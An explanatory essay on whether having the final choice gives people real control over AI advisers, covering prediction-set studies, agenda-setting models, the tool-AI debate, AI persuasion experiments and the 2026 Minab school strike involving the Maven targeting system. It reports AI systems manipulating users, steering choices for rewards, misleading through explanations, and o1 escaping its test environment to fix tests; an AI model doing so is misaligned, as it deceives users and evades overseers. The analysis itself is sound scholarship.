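Straitouri and colleagues picked the best $\varepsilon$ from the same games they used for the comparison, and they report no check on separate games. This favours the pair, because with about 40 settings and some luck in every average, the setting with the highest average was probably lucky as well as good. They also tried an $\varepsilon$ of 0, which is nearly the same as the AI playing alone, so the best setting was almost certain to match or beat the AI even if people had contributed nothing.

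There is some protection against this. Before the study, Straitouri and colleagues ran simulations with artificial players, based on a pilot with 30 volunteers. The simulations fixed the amount of noise and showed that the best settings probably lay between 0 and 0.3. Several settings in the real study also beat the AI. When the researchers pooled the games from 0.08 to 0.12, the difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01). However, that range surrounds the winning value, and an ordinary t-test doesn't account for how the games were chosen.

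The advantage over unaided people is far too large for this selection to explain, but the advantage over the AI could shrink or disappear in a repeat. A repeat would be fairly cheap, since the whole study cost £5,280 and the repeat would need to test new players in only one setting.

Two other gaps in the design matter for advisers. No version of the game showed players the list but let them choose outside it, so the study can't show that they did better because they were restricted to it. They might have done just as well if the screen had faded the poorer tiles but still let players click them. The AI also saw the full state of the game, so players knew nothing about it that the AI didn't. Straitouri and colleagues motivate the method with people who do have private knowledge, such as a doctor who has talked to her patient. If the players had had such knowledge, the best list might have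 been longer and the benefit of having a person larger.

### When the person knew the answer

A player who correctly sees that a faded tile is about to set a dense patch of forest alight can do nothing about it. If the tile burns through, the system has led to a worse outcome than she would have reached on her own. Similarly, in the preliminary tests in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), a physician could review only the findings that an algorithm had marked as present, so the physician could not correct any that it had wrongly marked as absent.

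Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study this objection to their own group's method in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. A system causes *counterfactual harm* when a person who would have been right alone is wrong because she used it. Jonathan Richens and others had earlier defined this harm by starting with people who already use the system and asking what they would have done without it. Measuring harm this way requires putting the system into use, which may cause that harm. Straitouri and colleagues instead start with decisions that people made alone and ask how the list would have changed those decisions.

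Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs unaided and gets 760 right. The software then lists possible labels for each photograph, but 50 of the lists lack the right one. The person had labeled 30 of those 50 photographs correctly, so having to choose from the lists would have turned at least 30 right answers into wrong ones.

The figure of exactly 30 for harm depends on the assumption that a shorter list never turns a right answer wrong if it still contains that answer. Harm then occurs only when the list leaves out an answer she knew, and the rate is 3 per cent. Nobody can verify the assumption, because the same person can't face the same photograph for the first time both with and without the list. It may also be false, because removing a decoy that helped her see which option was best could lead her to choose something else.

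Straitouri and colleagues therefore offer a weaker assumption, that shorter lists containing the right answer make people no less accurate on average. Experiments can test this, and the earlier photograph study supports it, except perhaps for very easy images. But the assumption still allows lists to help some people and mislead others. In the example, the lists for 950 photographs contained the right label, and she got 220 of those photographs wrong when working alone. With the lists, she would make at most 220 errors on those photographs, but in the worst case all of them would be on photographs she had got right alone. The harm could therefore range from 30 to 250 cases. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range is often wide.

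A designer who accepts the stronger assumption can set a limit on harm in advance. The method needs $n$ past cases that people decided alone. If $\hat H$ is the share of those cases that a given cutoff would have harmed, the cutoff is acceptable when

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat H + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \text{limit}$$

The second term adjusts for small samples. For a limit of 1 per cent, the designer needs at least 99 past cases, even if the lists would have caused no harm in any of them. The limit applies to the average, so the harm could still fall mostly on one group of patients. The limit also counts every error equally, although missing a cancer is worse than missing a rash.

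On the distorted photographs, every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. Settings that caused less harm tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate ones exceeded a 1 per cent limit on harm.

Whether that counts against binding lists depends partly on the alternative. Counterfactual harm includes the right answers that a list spoils but not the wrong ones it corrects. If a list spoils 30 answers and corrects 100, a hospital that doesn't use it will misdiagnose 70 more patients. But the 30 include patients whose doctor knew the right diagnosis and was not allowed to give it. It seems reasonable to give these cases extra weight, since letting doctors override the list might have prevented those errors. However, the photograph study suggests that overrides would also prevent some of the 100 corrections.

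### Asking the person for a list first

A different design tries to protect what the person already knows. In the method of Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the expert first writes down the answers she considers plausible. The software then removes some of them and adds others. The designer sets two rates:

- how often the software may drop the right answer when the expert had included it
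- how often it must add the right answer when she had missed it

When the problem is fully known, Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists meeting both conditions use two cutoffs. For example, the software might keep a diagnosis the doctor named if its probability is at least 5 per cent, but add one she didn't name only if its probability is at least 30 per cent. A diagnosis with a probability of 10 per cent would then be on the list only if the doctor had named it.

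Noorani and colleagues tested the joint lists on images, medical questions and numerical predictions. They could tune the lists to contain the right answer more often than the person's or the AI's own list, to be shorter, or both. They did not measure what people then chose from the lists. The doctor may also change her behaviour once she knows how the software edits her list, for instance by naming everything she can think of. Noorani and colleagues have a version that adjusts the cutoffs as results come in. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the idea to several rounds of exchange and lets users define what counts as harm.

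This limits how often the software discards good human judgement, but the software still makes the final changes to the list. If that list is binding, it can exclude the diagnosis a doctor believes is correct, and she cannot choose it.

### Is a confined person still in command?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez defend binding lists by pointing out that experts already use systems that limit them, such as aircraft automation that prevents pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is partly fair, since few people would say that a pilot has lost command because automation prevents her from stalling the aircraft. But that automation blocks actions that are dangerous in themselves, whereas an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 blocks actions that an AI rates as only somewhat worse than the one it rates highest. The blocked actions can include the one the pilot has good reason to want.

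*Human-controllable AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard for high-risk work: AI should serve only as a support tool, and human choices must truly shape the outcome. The fire game does poorly by that standard because replacing the player with the AI changed the average loss by only about 2 per cent, although her choices may have mattered more in individual games. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) treats the ability to exclude options as a power separate from the authority to act.

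A fire chief who requires her crew to choose from the list is in command in Muller's wide sense, because she decides how to use AI. Her decision doesn't put the crew member in command. When only one tile is available, the crew member has nothing to choose, and when three are available, she can choose among them but has no say over $\varepsilon$.

Letting her raise $\varepsilon$ to 1 whenever she disagrees with the list would make the option set open again. She would then have to judge when to trust the machine, which binding lists were meant to make unnecessary. The photograph study partly avoided restricting participants to the list, since they could pick any label when it was empty. However, the list was empty only when the classifier found no label plausible, so this didn't help participants when the classifier was confidently wrong.

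If the software's recommendations had been binding in the Hamburg diversion, no pilot could have gone to Berlin, however well she understood the traffic at Hanover. One untested possibility is to let the person choose something outside the list only after reporting a fact the software lacks, such as "Hamburg's traffic is diverting to Hanover". Simply preferring Berlin would not be enough. The software would still need to tell relevant facts from excuses in situations its designers had not foreseen.

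## Does having the final choice give a person control?

A player who can choose only among three burning tiles knows that somebody has limited her. Most advisers leave people freer than that. A driver can reject every route on her screen, which makes it natural to think that she controls her journey. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The person sets the goal.
2. The person can judge the options.
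3. Nothing happens unless the person chooses it.
4. Therefore the person controls the outcome.

Any of the three premises can be false in practice. Even if all three are true, the conclusion can still be false, because none of them covers who draws up the list of options.

### Whoever writes the proposal

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed local votes on public spending. For example, a school superintendent proposes a budget and the residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The paper assumes that the proposer wants to spend as much as possible, knows what the voters want, and is the only one who can put a proposal to the vote.

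A version with one voter, the chooser, shows the effect. Budgets run from 0 to 100. The chooser wants 50 and always prefers a budget nearer to 50. The proposer wants 90, and the fallback is 20.

If the proposer offers 79, she accepts, because 79 is 29 away from what she wants and 20 is 30 away. (At 80 she is indifferent. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so 80 is the most she would accept.) She knew her goal, judged the offer correctly and could have blocked it, yet the result is much closer to what the proposer wants than to what she wants. Her choice loss is zero, since she took the better of the two budgets she could choose between. All of her loss is *set loss*, which is how much worse the best option shown is than the best option available.

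A longer list does not necessarily help the voter. If the proposer offers 79, 85 and 90, she still takes 79, although the vote now looks more like a free choice. If she can add her own option, she writes in 50 and gets it. A rival proposer would also help her, because he could beat 79 by offering 70, and the two would then keep lowering their offers toward 50. A driver who consults two route planners benefits in the same way, unless both use the same data and formula.

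Real committees appear to be vulnerable too. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), from the California Institute of Technology, reports that a person who controls only the agenda can, in some circumstances, control what a group decides. Nobody knew at the time how wide the range of those circumstances was.

### What happens if she refuses

The worse the fallback, the more the proposer can get. With a fallback of $q$ below 50, the highest budget the chooser will accept is $100 - q$:

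| Fallback | Highest budget she accepts | Budget the proposer offers | Distance from what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 35 | 65 | 65 | 15 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 40 |

Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without asking them, because that tax raises the fallback, which is what voters get if they reject a proposal. In another of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, three voters approve a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred a cheaper one.

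They also suggested testing the theory with school districts in Oregon, which could spend an amount based on their 1916 budgets, raised by 6 per cent a year, without a vote. In many districts that amount was zero or close to it. Other things being equal, those districts should spend more than districts that had a large budget in 1916, because their voters would be left with less school funding if they rejected a proposed budget.

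A person who rejects all of an adviser's options has to rely on what she can do without it. A driver who knows the city can easily refuse three bad routes, but a visitor may have to take one of them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions that drivers who follow satellite navigation lose the skill they would need to check it. If this is right, the right to refuse gives regular users less control each year, even if the software stays the same.

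The model also complicates the idea that people gain control by setting the goal. To find the limit of 80, the proposer must know what the chooser wants, and people tell an adviser this when they consult it. If she claimed to want 35, the proposer would offer 50, which is as far from 35 as the fallback is, and she would get what she actually wants. Honesty is best with an adviser that serves her, but with this proposer it leaves her 30 points from what she wants.

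### Does an adviser want anything?

The comparison with a superintendent doesn't fit most software, because he has reasons to want a larger budget, while a route planner has no stake in which route the driver takes. If the planner's formula omits something that matters to her, it will make mistakes, but they won't depend on what she is willing to accept. It is as likely to offer 90, which she would refuse, as 79, which she would accept. Finding 79 takes some skill, because it depends on her limit.

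Training can teach software to steer people's choices even if the software wants nothing. For example, a developer might reward a shopping adviser during training with the commission on each sale. The adviser then gets no reward when customers refuse a suggestion, and a larger reward when they accept a more expensive one. After enough trials, it will tend to suggest products priced just below the point at which customers refuse. Nobody has to program this rule or even know that the adviser follows it.

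Rewarding acceptance alone would be safer, because the adviser would get the same reward for any accepted option and gain nothing by aiming above 50. But it would learn to offer whatever people think is close to 50, which is harmless only if they can tell whether an option really is.

Recommendation systems already learn from results in this way. Gwern gives the example of YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions bring. A person using an adviser therefore has reason to ask what its developer rewarded, even if the adviser plainly has no desires.

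### The right to decide and the power to decide

An honest adviser can still end up making the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often have little real authority.

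In the model that Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole use, a manager and her subordinate consider at least three projects that look identical until somebody investigates them. The manager learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate learns it with probability $e$. He then reports whichever of his findings he likes. If she has learned the facts herself, she picks her favourite project. If she hasn't, she approves his proposal, because at least one of the projects would be very bad for her and she can't tell which. Leaving out the cost of her investigation, she can expect

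$$E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B$$

where $B$ is the value of her favourite project and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well his favourite serves her on average.

Suppose she is informed 20 per cent of the time and he is informed 90 per cent of the time. In 100 decisions, she chooses for herself in 20, approves his proposal in 72 and does nothing in the other 8, when neither is informed. She has formal authority over all 100 decisions but real authority over only 20. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, she gets about 85 per cent of what she would get if she always had her favourite option. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, she gets 56 per cent. If she refused every proposal she was not informed about, she would get only 20 per cent, so she is right to approve his proposals in both cases.

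A doctor who accepts nearly everything her software suggests may be lazy, or she may be sensibly following a better-informed adviser. Either way, the software has most of the real authority. She can be content with that if its aims are close to hers, as an airline passenger is content not to fly the plane, but she is then getting good results without being the one in control.

The person making the final choice could regain some authority by investigating the adviser's plans more. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that prevent this, and both are common when software produces advice quickly. The problem is harder if the adviser is so much more capable than she is that no amount of investigation would let her judge its plans.

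### The case for "tool AI"

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to work out a goal that an AI far more intelligent than people could safely pursue. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the goal first. He thought it much safer not to let the system act.

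His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the user change the settings or ignore the result. He described two kinds of program that begin with the same step:

| | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would score highest, given the data | The same |
| Step 2 | Carry out that action | Explain the action, its likely effects and other actions that score well |

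Neither of the tool's steps instructs it to bring about a high score in the world, so Karnofsky concluded that the software has "no reason to try to 'trick' me". It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong action first, but it would not mislead anyone on purpose. The tool he described is like a proposer in the budget vote who has no favourite budget. He also thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so a tool version would usually be available.

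### Plans that nobody can read

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012), responding for the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, doubted that explaining a system's recommendation to a person is as simple as it sounds. Deep Blue, the chess computer, might tell a player to move a pawn or lose the game. If the player asks why, the true answer is that it searched billions of sequences of moves. Similarly, an AI planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. The person can't tell from the sequence whether the protein will fold into the right shape, so she has to either trust the plan without checking it or reject it.

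The obvious fix is to demand plans that people can understand. But the programmer must turn that demand into a formula, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the simple formulas go wrong:

- If the formula rewards accurate predictions, a bleak prediction can score well by coming true. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The software replies that she will certainly die soon, she ends her life, and the disease is gone at no cost.
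- If it rewards good results, a false explanation scores better than a true one whenever it leads the person to do what the formula counts as good.
- If it rewards the person's happiness, it favours persuading her to take drugs.

Karnofsky's design partly answers this, because his tool chooses its explanation by fixed rules rather than by predicting how the user will react. A route planner similarly always displays a map and a travel time. I think the real disagreement in the exchange is over whether fixed rules are enough.

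A person choosing a route can read the facts that matter. A plan with a million parts has too many facts to read, so something has to select a few, and the rule for selecting them is itself a formula. Gwern passes on a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out the one drawback people care about, or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

Language models have weakened Karnofsky's position here. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, so training for approval has shaped the models' explanations as well as their plans.

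### Checking a plan without understanding it

One of Yudkowsky's own examples points to a limit on his objection. Computer scientists needed decades to find a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and he uses this to show how much original research a good planner would have to do. But anyone can check a solution by making the moves and seeing whether the colours line up, without knowing how the computer found it.

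She still can't tell whether a shorter solution exists, just as a driver can't tell whether her planner left out a better route.

The cancer protein falls between the cube and the chess move in how easily a person can check it. A laboratory can make a little of it and measure its shape, and a trial can show whether patients recover. Both checks involve trying the action early and on a small scale. This suits decisions whose effects show up quickly and can be undone, but it is little use to a commander who will fight a battle only once. How well a person can judge an adviser's plans therefore depends on the decision as well as on how clever the adviser is.

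In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed oracles, which only answer questions, and tools. As Gwern summarises it, Bostrom accepted that people could confine an oracle fairly easily and check some of its answers with little effort. He worried that it might steer its users toward easy questions, or make the world simpler so that its predictions came true. An oracle that worked perfectly would also give its owner enormous power to misuse. He thought tools would produce dangerous "creative" plans once the software searched well enough. A plan can be dangerous without any motive behind it if it happens to score highest.

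*Tools want to become agents* describes a person who asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources she has. The tool itself may be her most effective resource, so the best plan may be to let it act. If she chooses that plan, she gives up all the later choices to the tool.

### An AI that answers questions but proposes nothing

A newer proposal is meant to remove goals from the system altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call for a non-agentic "Scientist AI". It would form theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer is. They want it to help human researchers and to serve as a guardrail on AI agents, for example by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

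A Scientist AI would predict what happens if a person takes a given action and leave the search for actions to somebody else, whereas Karnofsky's tool recommends actions and so has to search for ones that score well. A Scientist AI would therefore be more useful to a person choosing from a list as a check on the adviser than as the adviser. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it would make the manager more likely to be informed without her having to rely on what her subordinate chooses to report.

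Somebody has to define harm before a guardrail system can estimate it, and people may forget to mention some of their objectives. A guardrail that blocks actions also shortens the person's list of options, so its designers would have to decide who may overrule it. The system is still a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that developers can build one to match the most capable agents.

### Advisers that change what people want

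Even a person who can check every fact needs to keep her own view of what matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems can move people's opinions. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political.

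| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Extra shift from AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the last round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. This coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

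The effect extends to behaviour. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A designer could therefore reduce an adviser's influence by keeping its messages short, but that influence would still not be small, because the restricted AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

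These results show what AI can do when someone tells it to persuade. An adviser told to set out three options fairly might push much less. A shift in opinion also isn't always a loss of control, since people who learn relevant facts ought to change their minds. The main measure was how far people's opinions moved, which doesn't distinguish learning from loss of control. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more), and people usually consult advisers about things they don't know well.

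In the budget vote, if the proposer persuades the chooser to want 55 instead of 50, the highest budget she will accept rises from 80 to 90, which is everything he hoped for. The scale is not comparable with the one in the experiments, but the example shows why a proposer who already writes the list would still try to persuade her. She would also feel that the choice was more her own, because 90 is now no further from what she wants than the fallback is.

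### Free choices with a result that nobody chose

A driver's choice of route may determine very little, even if nothing happens to her until she makes it. Gwern points out that route planners are made for people to follow, and that traffic changes when enough people do. One possible result is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes every journey slower.

In a simple example, 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes to the same town. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a route planner starts showing a shortcut that takes almost no time and lets drivers use both narrow stretches and neither wide one. Everybody takes it, so each narrow stretch now takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. A driver who went back to her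 old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so she keeps taking the shortcut.

All 4,000 drivers chose freely, and each picked the fastest route available, but each now loses 15 minutes. If anyone can control the travel time, it is the company that decides whether the planner shows the shortcut.

### Will anyone keep the person's choice?

A person can have the final choice only as long as somebody builds systems that wait for it. Gwern expects competition to discourage building them. His simplest argument is that people want advice only as a means to a result. A driver, for example, wants to arrive and would happily skip the driving. Waiting for a person also slows the system down. If she accounts for half the time a trade takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed.

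His best example is advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the programs suggest moves and won by choosing well among them. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, and the human's job became mostly preparing openings. For some years, a person and a program together played better than either alone, but the programs improved until the person's choices did more harm than good.

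Gwern also argues that systems that act become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect, test their guesses and learn from the results. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can restrict itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so it doesn't show that the agent is as safe or that choosing a slightly worse tool would be a mistake.

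Karnofsky gave one reply to the argument from competition. He considered a race in which programmers release agents to gain power, and argued that people in such a hurry would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the right response is security measures to stop them. This is a fair point against the institute, but it implies that tools might not win without enforcement.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is more optimistic. In Gwern's summary, Drexler argues that AI tools for narrow tasks will win economically despite the benefits of agency. A person could then use many limited services instead of one general planner, which should make each piece of advice easier to check. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* still quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of the danger from agents is "assumed, not debated".

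Much of a language model's ability comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, which suggests that a system can become very capable before it acts at all. But a developer can then turn the same model into an agent with relatively little extra work. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A developer who wants a system only to advise therefore has to withhold the access that would let it act.

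Chess is also unusually unfavorable to the human, because everyone agrees on what winning means and the player knows nothing about the position that the program doesn't. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one is partly deciding what counts as a good result, and a more capable program can't make that decision better for her in the way it can find a better chess move. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents. People seem most likely to keep the final choice where the decision depends on what they value, or where a law or a profession requires it.

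### When the conclusion does follow

Someone with the final choice controls the outcome, as far as anyone can, if these conditions hold:

- She can add an option of her own, or refuse the whole list and fall back on something she can live with.
- She can check what matters to her about each option, by understanding it, by testing it or by asking someone who has no stake in her answer.
- Nobody has trained or paid the adviser to get a particular answer from her.
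- The software can't act before she chooses, and the result doesn't depend mainly on what other people do with the same advice.

Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. If a chooser can add 50 as her own option, a proposer who wants 90 poses little threat to her, provided that he can't talk her out of choosing 50. With a trustworthy adviser, she will get good results even if she can't check its plans, but this doesn't give her more control.

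A driver using an ordinary route planner in her home town on a quiet morning meets all four conditions. A patient whose doctor's software lists two operations is in a weaker position. She can refuse both, but she would still have the disease, and she can't test an operation before having it. A second opinion would help with both problems if the second doctor gave it before seeing the list, because he could propose a third treatment as well as judge the first two.

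## How speed and volume turn choosing into approving

Every way of checking an adviser's options takes time, including getting a second opinion. A person with one decision to make can often find that time. If she has a hundred, and the software produces more while she works, she may have to stop checking to keep up.

*Choosing* means comparing different ways to reach a goal, with enough time and information to reject them all. *Approving* means passing each item in a queue unless something looks wrong with it. A driver comparing three routes is choosing, but a manager who receives 160 finished delivery routes and must release them all by evening is approving, even though no van leaves without her consent.

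### Why the check gets shorter

Suppose the manager used to plan the routes by hand. Each one took her 50 minutes to draw up and 10 minutes to check, so she finished eight in an eight-hour day. Then she gets a planner that draws up a route in one minute. She or her employer can spend the saved time in different ways:

| | Routes per day | Minutes for checking each route |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8 | 10 |
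| Planner, same number of routes | 8 | 59 |
| Planner, same check | 43 | 10 |
| Planner, 160 vans to send out | 160 | 2 |

In the second row, she has more control than before. In the last row, she has formal authority over twenty times as many routes, but two minutes is only enough to spot an obvious fault, such as a route to the wrong town. She can't work out an alternative in that time, so she no longer asks which route is best.

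The pressure is mostly toward the last row. When she planned by hand, checking took a sixth of the time she spent on each route. With the planner, a ten-minute check takes ten of the eleven minutes, so an employer who wants more speed has almost nothing else to cut. Planning by hand also made her look at every road, and some of the pilots who sketched their own routes noticed danger in the same way. Using the planner removes that check, even though nobody decided to drop it.

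The number of mistakes also grows with volume. If one route in 200 is badly wrong and she misses it, eight routes a day produce one bad trip every 25 days. At 160 routes a day, there are four bad trips every five days, even though the planner is no less accurate than she was.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, handles targets roughly as the planner handles vans. According to Military Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display, classifies targets and recommends weapons. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports for the news site Semafor that staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, and work that took hours or days now takes minutes. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority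 targets in its 2026 air campaign against Iran, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

Reports differ on what Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, does. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents. Military Times reports that it also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, which would give it much more influence over what people see first.

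A ranked list of targets is not an option set in the sense used so far, because a commander with enough missiles can approve every target on it. A driver who takes one of three routes gives up the other two, so she has to compare them. The commander can use the ranking to decide whether to strike a naval base before a radar station, but she can't tell from it whether the site is still a naval base.

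Maven is closer to an adviser when it recommends a weapon, because different weapons are different ways to destroy the same target. An option set for the whole campaign would contain alternative plans for one goal. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which recounts a Bloomberg investigation, reports that officials described that goal as paralysing Iran's military before it could respond. One plan might strike 1,000 sites on the first day, and another only the 700 whose records staff had checked that month. A commander comparing the two could see how much certainty she would give up to strike the other 300. With a single ranked list, she would have to think of that comparison herself.

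### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission later put the toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

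The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the sequence below rests on satellite images and on officials who spoke anonymously:

1. In 2013 the building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and it had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch.
2. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets.
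3. The database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility.
4. In late February 2026 diplomatic talks collapsed and the US government ordered a very large opening assault. Staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days.
5. Maven received the uncorrected record with the others and included the site among its recommended targets for the first day.
6. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target and remained confident that it was military.

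The second step reflected long-standing problems with the official database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, describes the database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement is years late.

The sixth step shows why adding reviewers may not help. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 80 per cent of errors, only one error in 125 gets past all of them. But if all three start from the same incorrect record, they are likely to make the same mistake. The New Indian Express, in its reconstruction of the case, concludes that the reviewers had "no independent reason to challenge" what was in front of them.

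That may be too generous, because CNN reported in July that the targeting databases contained warnings that some Iranian records were badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The copy of CNN's report carried by the television station KEYT lists the strike on the school among those they approved this way.

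A warning of this kind means that somebody should check the target again, not that the target is wrong. Someone choosing among a few plans has time to do that, but someone clearing a queue before a deadline delays every later record by stopping to check one. The more records have warnings, the harder it is to stop for any of them.

Another check, called target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, used it. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

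The military also had specialists in civilian harm, whose job was to ask who lives and works around a target. Asking that might have led them to evidence outside the targeting record. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched their programme in 2022 and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News. NDTV reports that no such specialist reviewed the school site and that the rules didn't require a review.

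### Was the software to blame?

Many people immediately suspected AI. In March, Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, rejected this. They said the compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours. They thought people had failed to notice changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school. Software that searched the internet or compared old images with new ones might have caught the error.

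Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. They too described outdated intelligence, but they also pointed to the compressed schedule, the staff cuts and an over-reliance on AI. According to NDTV's account of the investigation, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why.

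Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in that data, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that people who use such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Albergotti's sources answered the charge that AI had mistaken a school for a military site. Apparently it hadn't, because the mistake was already in the database. Bloomberg's sources described people who checked less because they thought the software was checking. Palantir's denial is compatible with both accounts, since Maven can work exactly as the contract specifies while its users believe it does more.

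Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Military Times. These figures matter when software has to find a hidden vehicle in an image, but have little bearing on Minab, where the military already had the building's coordinates and a label for it.

It is unclear whether the school would have escaped the strike without Maven. Defense One (2026) takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. But slower reviews had also failed. According to The Decoder, the record had been wrong for about a decade, and staff had reviewed the building several times without correcting it.

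On the other hand, without the software the planners might have had fewer targets ready for the first day and had to leave some for later. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the school would have been among them. The evidence of over-reliance is plausible but still comes from anonymous officials. EconoTimes noted on 23 October that the Pentagon had not announced a date for releasing its findings.

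### One target every 86 seconds

The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, which seems to be how long a person had to review each one.

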